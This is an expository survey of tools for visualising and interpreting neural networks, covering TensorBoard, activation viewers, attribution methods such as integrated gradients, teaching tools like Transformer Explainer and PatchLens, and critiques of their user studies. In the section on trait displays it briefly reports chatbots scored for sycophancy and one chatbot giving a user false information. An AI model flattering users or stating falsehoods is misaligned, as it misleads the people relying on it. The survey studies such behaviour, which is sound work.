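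A saved model file normally contains the structure and the final weights but no record of training, so a diagram drawn from it can't show whether the early layers failed to learn.

### Maintenance in 2026

Google still maintains TensorBoard but has stopped developing it. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) announced in March that work on TensorBoard and several related projects would be limited to security and bug fixes, updates for new versions of other software, and critical fixes from outside contributors. For new work in generative AI, they recommend Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch instead of TensorFlow. Releases had already slowed from seven in 2024 to two in 2025, and there were none in 2026 by 22 May, according to the release list on Google's *TensorBoard lets you watch Tensors Flow* page. The latest, version 2.20.0, dates from July 2025 and does little more than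 adapt TensorBoard to a newer version of Python, according to NewReleases' *pypi tensorboard 2.20.0* page.

Some TensorBoard features no longer work for everyone. According to TensorBoard's release notes, Google has shut down TensorBoard.dev, a service for sharing results online, and TensorBoard's plugins support only Keras 2, although TensorFlow has used Keras 3 by default since version 2.16. Posit, which publishes a version of Keras for the programming language R, marks the option to log the graph as "not supported at this time". A builder who starts a project with current software may therefore get curves and weight histograms but no graph view.

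Some extensions to Model Explorer come from outside Google. The chip designer Arm provides extensions for examining models built for its processors, and covers them in its course *Inspect model artifacts and runtime profiles with Google Model Explorer*.

### Looking further inside

Visualisation researchers have built tools that go beyond curves and histograms to show individual layers and filters. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) designed DeepEyes to run during training. It shows which layers have learned a stable set of patterns, so the builder can examine them before training ends. It also helps to identify degenerate filters, which respond to nothing or to almost everything. A layer with many of these is probably too large, and the builder can shrink it and retrain. The evidence for DeepEyes comes from use cases in which Pezzotti and colleagues themselves compressed, reshaped or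 adapted networks.

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced CNNVis, a tool for convolutional networks. It clusters the neurons in a layer and shows each cluster as image patches that strongly activate its neurons. Like TensorBoard's graph view, it bundles connections to keep the diagram legible, but it groups neurons by their behaviour rather than by names the programmer chose. Liu and colleagues tried it on several networks and described the results as generally positive.

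Spinner, who also led the work on explAIner, and his colleagues argue in the iNNspector paper that model builders have had to choose between two kinds of tool. TensorBoard and its commercial counterpart Weights & Biases work with almost any model but allow only shallow debugging. Research systems allow thorough analysis but rarely transfer to a different architecture or task. iNNspector is an open-source attempt to combine the two. It records a series of experiments and lets the builder move from a set of models down to a single neuron.

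At the top level, iNNspector draws a graph whose nodes are entire models, showing which model was derived from which and what changed. In the vanishing-gradient example, the sigmoid network would be the first generation, and the ReLU and skip-connection versions would be its two descendants. The builder could then relate each design change to its effects while relying less on memory or file names. Spinner and colleagues involved intended users more than many projects in this field have. They interviewed model developers before designing the system, and afterwards evaluated it with three real-world use cases and a user study with developers and data analysts. They conclude that it is effective and usable.

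Lai, Luan and Tao (2023), in *Explore Your Network in Minutes*, address the same lack of flexibility by letting builders design their own interfaces. Their toolkit, NNVisBuilder, provides common data transformations and interactive displays that a programmer can combine for a PyTorch network. They used it to reproduce several existing systems, which is good evidence that the toolkit is flexible, but it doesn't show that builders who make their own interfaces find faults any faster.

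These tools can reveal some of what a network has learned, which TensorBoard's main panels seldom do. Suppose that every espresso in Tiny VGG's training and validation photographs was in a white cup. The network might learn to recognise white cups. TensorBoard would show falling loss, high validation accuracy, gradients reaching every layer and a graph that matched the design. A builder using CNNVis might notice that the neurons most active for espresso respond to patches of white china, but only if they thought to examine a network that appeared to be working.

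## What do tools for people who apply a finished model show?

People who apply a network often know the subject it is applied to well. They can supply examples with known answers and notice when a prediction makes no sense. They usually can't redesign the network, so their tools focus on particular inputs. Some display the activations those inputs produce. Others let people change an input and watch the output, or colour the parts of the input that contributed most to the output.

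### Activations for familiar examples

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ACTIVIS*, describe a tool that they designed with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Some of these people kept their own test cases, such as "Let's take a cab", which a model that detects travel plans ought to recognise. Others had too much data for this and preferred to compare groups, such as articles on different topics. ActiVis puts single inputs and groups in one display. The user picks a layer from a diagram of the network, and a matrix appears with one column per neuron and one row per input or group. Darker circles mean stronger activations. A group's row shows each neuron's mean activation over the group $G$:

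$$\bar a_{G,j} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} a_j(x)$$

In one scenario, an imaginary user called Susan has trained a network to sort questions into six categories. It often classifies questions that ask for a number as requests for a description. Many of these misclassified questions begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", and so do many requests for descriptions. Susan groups all the questions that start this way and adds the group to the matrix as a new row. The rows for the six categories look distinct, but the new row has no visible pattern. She concludes that the network may not have learned to tell the two uses of "What is" apart, and trains new versions that consider longer runs of words.

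She could be misreading the row. A neuron with an activation of 1 for half the questions in the group and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5, the same as a neuron with an activation of 0.5 for every question. Yet the first neuron might separate the two kinds of question perfectly. Some Facebook researchers had a similar worry about summary statistics during the design work, so Kahng and colleagues added a scatter plot of the activations, with one dot per input.

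Three Facebook employees then each spent an hour trying ActiVis on their own models. One, a data scientist, found neurons that never became active and pairs of very different texts that produced similar activations. She decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the model improved.

LSTMVis, which Strobelt and colleagues built for recurrent networks, starts from a passage of text. The user selects a phrase and a threshold $\ell$, and the tool collects the set $S_1$ of units whose activations stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or after it. The tool then searches the rest of the data for similar passages. For a candidate running from word $a$ to word $b$, it computes

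$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

where $h_{t,c}$ is the activation of unit $c$ at word $t$. It ranks the candidates by the number of units that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share and lists the best 50. Coloured labels, such as parts of speech, help the user see what the matches have in common.

Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches were other noun phrases, although nobody had trained the network to recognise noun phrases. This is suggestive, but the list contains only the closest matches to one hand-picked phrase. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't confirm or reject such a hypothesis, so they ran a separate check. They computed $S_1$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated collection and found that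 the two kinds formed separate clusters.

A genomics researcher contacted the LSTMVis developers after its release and used the tool on his own DNA model. He noticed that one layer used very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. Casual visitors got less out of the tool. Only about 10% of website visitors tried the online demo, and most of those looked only at the data sets from the introductory video.

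Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, interviewed engineers and researchers at Google and found three things that people wanted to do with embeddings. The first was to inspect a point's neighbours. In a music recommender, the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" should include "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go". The second was to look for clusters. For this the tool offers principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, and t-SNE, a non-linear method that tends to keep neighbours together. The third was to find meaningful directions. The user enters two search terms, $A$ and $B$, and the program averages the points whose labels match each one. The difference between the averages becomes an axis on which the program can place any point $e$:

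$$v = \bar e_A - \bar e_B, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{e \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Smilkov and colleagues used an axis between the averages of two groups to study common email phrases, and found a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks. But any two groups with different averages define an axis, so drawing one doesn't show that a network uses it.

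A newer viewer, *Embedding Atlas* (2025), can draw millions of points and link each one to other information about the item it represents. In its main example, a user filters 196,630 wine reviews by country and score, then clicks on an outlier to read the review.

### One wrong prediction, three tools

ActiVis and LSTMVis need access to a network's activations, which its owner may not provide. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) treats the model as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser program that supports similar experiments on text and can also display attention, embeddings and attributions. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a PyTorch library of attribution methods and an accompanying display, Captum Insights.

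Someone who suspects that a model makes mistakes could use them as follows.

| Step | What-If Tool | LIT | Captum Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a wrong prediction | Plot examples by score, or by whether the prediction was correct | Search the data or select errors from a table | Filter examples by class |
| Edit the input | Change any feature, or find the most similar example with a different prediction | Rewrite the text, or generate variants automatically | None described |
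| Compare groups | Accuracy and error rates by one or two features | Accuracy for any selection | None described |
| See what mattered | Plot the score as one feature varies | Heatmap over the words | Heatmap over the input, totals for text and image |

In an example from Wexler and colleagues, two models use census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person, a neural network gave a score of 0.336, meaning a low income, while a simple linear model predicted a high one. The person had a capital gain of $3,411, and raising it to $20,000 increased the network's score to 0.991.

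The tool can also search for the most similar person who received the other prediction. It divides differences in numerical features by each feature's standard deviation, so that a year of age and a dollar of capital gain don't count equally, and adds a penalty for each category that differs. For this person, the closest match was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. This looks odd, because raising the gain had also led to a prediction of high income. A plot of the score against capital gain showed that the network associated small gains with low incomes, but both large gains and no gain with high ones. About 90% of the people in the data had no capital gain, so a user who tried only larger values would have missed how the network treated most people's value for this feature.

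Text is just as easy to edit. Tenney and colleagues tested a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It had correctly labelled all 56 reviews that contained "not", including the negative "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie". A heatmap suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important. Removing "not" made the model's prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. Both results are sensible and are better evidence than the heatmap alone, because they show what the model does with a different sentence. But edits can produce unnatural inputs unlike anything in the training data. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretation Meets Safety* that this can make the resulting interpretations unfaithful to the model.

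Users compare groups to check whether an odd prediction is an isolated mistake or part of a pattern. In another test by Tenney and colleagues, a model had to decide whether a pronoun referred to a person with a given occupation, such as a technician, or to someone else, such as a customer. They selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers were women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was correct for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones.

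The What-If Tool also lets users act on such a comparison without retraining the model. In the census example, both models predicted high incomes for a much smaller share of women than of men, and the real incomes differed in the same direction. The tool can set a separate threshold for each group so that the model classifies similar shares of both as high earners, which in this case meant lowering the threshold for women and raising it for men. Other settings aim for equal accuracy or a different definition of fairness, and the user has to decide which is appropriate.

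Captum Insights is most useful for the last step, especially when a model combines several kinds of input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave a model a photograph and the question "what is on the picture", and it answered "elephant" with a probability of 0.55. Captum Insights showed how much the pixels and words contributed to the answer, with totals for the image and the question. Users can sometimes tell from such totals that a model is answering mainly from the wording of a question.

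The best evidence for the What-If Tool comes from people who used it to find faults. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that changing one feature never affected a model's predictions. The cause was a previously unnoticed bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in everyday use. Wexler and colleagues had also hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users needed a trained model and a data set to start, so in practice the tool's users had some experience of machine learning.

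The What-If Tool and the Embedding Projector both come with TensorBoard, which Google maintains but no longer develops. Both also exist in separate versions. ActiVis was part of Facebook's internal platform. In 2020, Tenney and colleagues wrote that LIT was under active development. Lee and colleagues still include LIT and Captum in their 2025 survey, which shows continued research interest but not that either tool is maintained in 2026. Anyone planning to rely on LIT or Captum Insights should check the latest release first.

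### How integrated gradients produces a heatmap

An input heatmap colours each part of an input, usually a pixel or a word, according to its attribution. The simplest choice of score is the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail:

$$f(x) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only possible cause. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the heatmap would show no contribution from $x$.

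Their solution, integrated gradients, is to collect gradients along the way. It requires a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, through the points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output $F$ changes along this line at the rate

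$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in the output:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha}_{\text{attribution of input } i}$$

Each term in the sum is the attribution of one input, so the attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the attribution of $x$ is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the whole change in output.

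A function with two inputs shows how the method divides credit. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with the input $(2, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The plain gradient is $(x_2, x_1) = (3, 2)$, which adds up to 5, although the output is 6. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives $(6, 6)$, which is twice too much. Integrated gradients follows the line $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$:

$$\text{for } x_1:\ 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{for } x_2:\ 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$$

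The result is $(3, 3)$, which adds up to 6. Equal shares are reasonable here, since the output would be zero without either factor.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5%. Choosing a baseline is harder, because the attributions for the same function and the same input can change completely:

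| Baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All four rows are correct. They differ because each compares $(2, 3)$ with a different baseline. If the baseline already has $x_1 = 2$, then $x_1$ doesn't change, so it gets no credit.

The same thing happens in photographs. With a black baseline, the attribution of a black pixel is zero however much the network relies on it, so a heatmap for an espresso would tend to understate the importance of the dark coffee. A white baseline would have the same effect on a white cup. Kokhlikyan and colleagues mention black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's score is close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the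 whole output. More than one baseline can meet this condition, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice an open question. Users can at least try several baselines and distrust any part of the heatmap that appears with only one.

Even with a fixed baseline, other methods also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller number, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. They consider it somewhat subjective which answer is better. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain requirements, but other researchers later found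 counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of requirements that single it out. A user who doesn't care about those requirements has no particular reason to prefer the method.

Captum also includes methods such as Grad-CAM that use a layer's activations. Completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the correct total. Checking whether a heatmap reflects what a network has learned requires separate tests, and people can easily trust an attractive heatmap too much.

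### Trait displays for chatbot designers

Lee and colleagues write that researchers have hardly explored how to present interpretations to people who make safety-critical decisions. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested one approach with members of the public. They recruited 80 people online and asked each to design an emotional-support chatbot by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation.

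The display relied on activations inside Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. For each of eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, Karny and colleagues had the model respond to 40 situations under pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached. They averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction $b$ for the trait. To score a new system prompt, they took the activations $a$ at its last token and measured how far they pointed in that direction:

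$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

Karny and colleagues rescaled the scores and showed them as a circular chart, with longer segments for stronger traits. To check the scores, they asked another model to write system prompts that called for a trait at five different levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the traits, but only 34% for hallucination. This check shows that the scores reflect what a prompt asks for, but not whether the finished chatbot behaves accordingly, because they didn't compare the scores with its conversations.

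The participants first wrote a prompt and predicted how strongly their chatbot would express each trait. Then 42 saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Both groups had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and revise the prompt.

The initial predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 trait labels that Karny and colleagues could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. The predictions still rose and fell with the scores, so participants had some idea of what their prompts would do. Karny and colleagues caution that converting the participants' ratings to the scale of the scores may have exaggerated the errors.

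Karny and colleagues found no evidence that the chart improved predictions, but they couldn't measure whether accuracy had changed because they didn't ask for new trait predictions afterwards. They asked only how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups gave similar answers. The chart didn't noticeably affect the designs either. People who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the final chatbots had similar trait scores.

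People still found the chart helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7. They also reported more trust in their chatbots, at 5.60 compared with 5.13 ($p = 0.042$). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. This was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance, and the change in trust from before the chat to after it didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because there was no sign that people understood their chatbots better.

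At least one participant got a useful warning from the chart. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw that the chatbot wasn't prioritising either, and then received false information from it.

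## Do teaching tools help newcomers understand?

Hundreds of thousands of people have tried the most popular teaching tool, but few studies have measured what they learn. The chatbot designers in Karny and colleagues' study liked the trait chart, but there was no sign that it helped them understand their chatbots better. The same could happen with a teaching tool, where it would matter more because people use these tools only to understand something.

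### What each tool lets a learner do

TensorFlow Playground, a web page from Google, lets a learner train a very small network and see the result at once. The data are dots of two colours, scattered over a plane. The network has to predict a dot's colour from its coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the page tints every point of the plane with the colour the network would predict there. The edge between the two tints is the decision boundary. If the network has no layers between its input and its output, the boundary consists of the points where

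$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b = 0$$

If a network has no hidden layer and its only inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, its boundary is a straight line. No choice of weights can make that line separate a cluster of blue dots from a ring of orange dots around them, and the learner can watch the training fail. With a hidden layer of three or more neurons, the boundary can bend into a closed shape. Adding $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ as inputs also works, even without a hidden layer, because the boundary can then be a circle.

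*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a tool that uses animation to show how error signals travel backwards through a network and when each weight changes, neither of which TensorFlow Playground shows. The learner chooses a table of data, such as measurements of flowers from three iris species, and sets the number of layers and neurons. During training, green pulses carry activations forward and red pulses carry error gradients back. A weight changes on the screen when the red pulse reaches its neuron. This order is best treated as an illustration, because TensorFlow.js, the library the tool uses, normally computes the whole gradient before updating all the weights together.

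CNN Explainer uses a trained network called Tiny VGG. The learner picks a photograph, clicks on one of the network's feature maps and watches the kernel slide across the previous layer's maps. This approach suits image networks because a feature map is itself a picture. Cho and colleagues point out that transformers are harder to draw because a token's vector doesn't look like anything.

LLM Visualization is a three-dimensional walkthrough of every matrix multiplication in a tiny GPT whose only task is to put six letters in alphabetical order. Cho and colleagues think that so much mathematics, without a simpler overview, may overwhelm beginners.

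Transformer Explainer begins with an overview of token vectors flowing through GPT-2 as coloured bands. It displays only one attention head at a time, although each of the model's twelve blocks has twelve. Clicking on the attention step opens an animation that multiplies queries by keys, scales the results, hides the later positions and applies the softmax. Another panel shows the scores for the next token. The learner can change the temperature there or choose a filter. The "top-k" filter keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, while "top-p" keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than $p$.

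AnimatedLLM leaves out most of the mathematics. It animates text generation and training, each in a simple and a detailed version. The interface comes in five languages, which lets a teacher show how differently a model splits Czech and English into tokens. *AnimatedLLM* reports generally positive feedback from outreach events for high-school students, but it doesn't report any test of what the students learned.

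### Model size, live computation and the learner's own input

Each of these tools involves a trade-off. A model that runs live in a browser has to be small enough for an ordinary computer to download and run, so Transformer Explainer uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights. AnimatedLLM replays recordings instead, so it can include newer models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, but the learner can choose only from prepared prompts. LLM Visualization shows every calculation but also fixes the prompt.

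| Tool | Model | Live computation | Learner's own input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Playground | A few neurons | Yes, including training | Network design and settings, not data |
| NeuroViz | A few neurons | Yes, including training | Yes, a table of data |
| CNN Explainer | Tiny VGG | Yes | Yes, a photograph |
| LLM Visualization | A tiny GPT | Yes | No |
| Transformer Explainer | GPT-2, smallest version | Yes | Yes, text |
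| AnimatedLLM | Several open models | No | No |
| PatchLens | Up to Llama-3.1-405B | Yes, on remote servers | Yes, text |

PatchLens runs a large model live on the learner's own text, and Lincroft and colleagues know of no other teaching tool that does this. Its models run on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service for researchers, so PatchLens works only while that service is available.

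Newcomers may have a different model in mind from the one a tool shows, even if that model is very large. In the workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before designing PatchLens, several philosophy students doubted that what they saw applied to their own questions, because the model was not a chatbot. Others were surprised that it predicted a next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. PatchLens now opens with slides on how the model differs from a chatbot.

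### Tests against blogs, videos and PDFs

A tool's popularity is weak evidence that people learn from it. Transformer Explainer had more than 563,000 users by spring 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*, but that count includes anyone who looks at the animation for even ten seconds.

Cho and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with a well-known blog post and a popular video series. They recruited 90 people online who were interested in text-generating AI but had little or no understanding of it, and assigned 30 to each. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz on topics such as what queries, keys and values do. Three machine learning instructors, including two of the tool's makers, helped set the learning objectives and review the questions.

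Users of Transformer Explainer answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group ($p = 0.021$ in both comparisons). These tests were one-sided, meaning they checked for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The results by topic also fit the idea that interactivity helps. Transformer Explainer did better than the blog on how a model picks the next token, which learners can experiment with. Scores were comparatively low on the feedforward block, the only topic without its own interactive display.

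People who watched the videos rated their own understanding about as highly as users of Transformer Explainer did, but scored lower on the quiz. One viewer rated theirs 4 out of 5, then admitted in the quiz that they didn't remember the details. Self-ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

The study by Cho and colleagues is the best evidence that a teaching tool works, but it excluded 38 of 128 participants for inattention, including people who spent less than five minutes on the material. Real learners also give up, and if more of them give up on one format than another, the comparison would look different outside the study. Participants took the quiz straight after the session, so it doesn't measure what they would remember a week later.

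Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, tested four interactive articles from Google about language models, fairness, diversity and the assumptions built into datasets. The article on language models lets readers blank out a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. Each of the 605 participants had one topic and either used the interactive article, read the same text as a PDF or had no tutorial. All answered questions before and after, in which they had to spot a problem with a use of AI and choose good remedies.

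On the language-model topic, scores fell in all three conditions, to 0.66 out of 1 with the interactive article, 0.68 with the PDF and 0.63 with no tutorial. The falls with the article and the PDF were statistically significant ($p = 0.01$), but the fall with no tutorial was not ($p = 0.11$). Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than the other topics because they work with probabilities. Lincroft and colleagues suspect the cause is how the article presents the model. Neither explanation accounts for the fall among people who saw no tutorial, if that fall was more than chance.

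Scores in the language-model group may have fallen because the later questions were harder, regardless of what people had learned. The first questions were about a model that summarises scientific papers, and the later ones were about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a legal brief. On the fairness topic, the later questions were probably easier, because even people with no tutorial improved, from 0.39 to 0.75. Readers of the interactive article improved less, from 0.47 to 0.77.

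Comparisons between conditions avoid this problem if everyone with the same topic got the same questions. After adjusting for earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the interactive articles and either the PDFs or no tutorial. On questions about the other topics, readers of the interactive articles did better than people without a tutorial, but not significantly better than readers of the PDFs. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that interactive simulations are effective, at least as far as the interactivity is concerned. In the language-model group, readers' ratings of their own AI literacy rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 while their scores fell.

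These questions were also about sensible uses of AI rather than how a network computes its output. Someone might know that a chatbot can invent court cases without knowing what a token is, so the study is not a direct test of tools like Transformer Explainer.

To evaluate NeuroViz, Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students to spend five to seven minutes on each of seven tools and then rate them, but the study didn't measure learning. NeuroViz received the highest usability score, 81 out of 100, though the difference from TensorFlow Playground's 78 was not significant. All the students had already studied neural networks, and one said that "a newcomer wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on".

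### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. This was a hard test, because both tools are interactive and Transformer Explainer had already done better than a blog and videos.

Clicking on a cell in PatchLens's grid of logit-lens words opens a ranked list of alternatives and dims the parts of the grid that couldn't have influenced that cell. Learners can also drag a cell onto a second prompt to run activation patching, as in the Colosseum example. A nine-unit tutorial provides 18 prompts that the designers checked in advance, and learners can also try their own. The designers added much of this guidance after ten philosophy students tried an early version. Nine of the students rated that version's usability, and their mean score was 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68.

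For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited adults online with no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in it. Most used generative AI several times a week. After exclusions, 32 people had used PatchLens and 29 had used Transformer Explainer. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions on material that either tool could teach, such as what a chatbot's model receives as input when a new conversation begins.

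| Measure | PatchLens (32) | Transformer Explainer (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Mean self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from −2.78 to 0.34. Because the interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer teaches more. The two tools may still be far from equal, since the interval also includes a deficit of 2.78 questions, more than a fifth of the test. Only a sizeable advantage for PatchLens is unlikely, because the interval reaches only about a third of a question in its favour.

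To show that two tools are about equally good, researchers must decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then find that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of one question, the interval would have to lie between −1 and 1, but this one extends well beyond that range.

The study was too small to do better. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

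$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.78 \approx 2.2 \text{ questions}$$

This matches the 2.20 that Lincroft and colleagues report as the smallest difference their design could reliably detect. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, detecting a difference of one question would take nearly five times as many people, about 300.

Other details make the gap harder to interpret. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without that question, the difference shrinks to 0.91. Putting the six excluded participants back reduces it to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group began with more interest in AI and the PatchLens group with more exposure to AI in the media, and adjusting for such imbalances increases the difference slightly, to 1.28. All these estimates favour Transformer Explainer,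 but every interval includes zero. Participants were not tested beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

The result for prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Of the 27 prompts run in Transformer Explainer, 26 only added words to the default sentence. Yet many participants in Cho and colleagues' study had named typing their own text as one of Transformer Explainer's most helpful features.

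Much of this difference probably comes from the tutorials. PatchLens shows nothing until the learner runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already displayed, and nine people never ran anything else. PatchLens users also tended to reuse the structure of the tutorial's examples with different content. To show that the model knows only what is in the prompt, the tutorial uses a prompt whose writer claims to have mentioned a favourite colour earlier; one participant tried the same with a favourite pet. Lincroft and colleagues infer that learners explore more after a tool shows them what kind of question to ask. This seems right, though the study can't separate that effect from the effect of PatchLens repeatedly inviting learners to write a prompt.

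PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand ($p = 0.009$). Ten of the 32 rated it below 7, compared with two of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens median of 7 out of 10 is still high, and a lower rating could mean that the explanation was clearer or that there was less to take in, since PatchLens teaches far fewer technical terms. About 10% of its users complained about jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users' difficulties were more often with the controls, and one never got the drag-and-drop step to work.

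### ELIA and scores near the ceiling

Another way to help inexperienced users is to put the explanation into words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that runs three kinds of analysis on a language model with seven billion weights. The first produces an attribution heatmap, the second compares a prompt's activations with those for familiar tasks such as translation, and the third draws a diagram of the features that contributed to the output. A second AI model receives each display and writes a short account of it. An automatic check against the underlying data confirmed between 87% and 100% of the claims in these accounts, depending on the display, though the model that wrote the accounts also judged some of the vaguer claims.

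Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the three kinds of analysis. Novices averaged 0.95 out of 1, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience with language models and score was 0.30, which was not significant ($p = 0.23$). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the AI-written explanations helped make up for users' lack of prior knowledge.

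The scores are too high to support this. With nine questions, an average of 0.95 means that novices missed about half a question each, so experts could outscore them by only about half a question on average. A harder test might have revealed a large gap between the groups.

Experience may still have made a difference, even though the correlation was not significant. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. The students were also all studying computer science, so their experience varied less than the word "novice" suggests.

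A more basic problem is that everyone used ELIA with its written explanations. The novices might have scored 0.95 from the displays alone, or because the wrong answers were easy to rule out. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. Eidt and Feldhus could test their claim by giving some novices the displays without the explanations and asking everyone harder questions. If the explanations close a knowledge gap, novices without them should fall further behind the experts than novices who have them.

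## What do interpretability researchers' tools show?

Interpretability researchers usually want to know what a unit, an attention head or a learned direction does across many inputs, whether or not the model has a fault. There are far too many of these to examine each from scratch, so many of the researchers' tools are catalogues with a page for each one.

### From image units to attention heads

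In 2015, Jason Yosinski and colleagues released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which showed how the units of an image network responded to live webcam video. Users could also select a unit to see the photographs that activated it most and a synthetic image made to activate it strongly. One channel responded to faces, although the network had no class for faces. Lucid, a library that Google researchers released in 2018, let programmers generate such synthetic images for other networks. In 2020, OpenAI published Microscope, a website of ready-made images for the units of eight well-known image networks, which let researchers send each other a link to a unit instead of the code for finding it.

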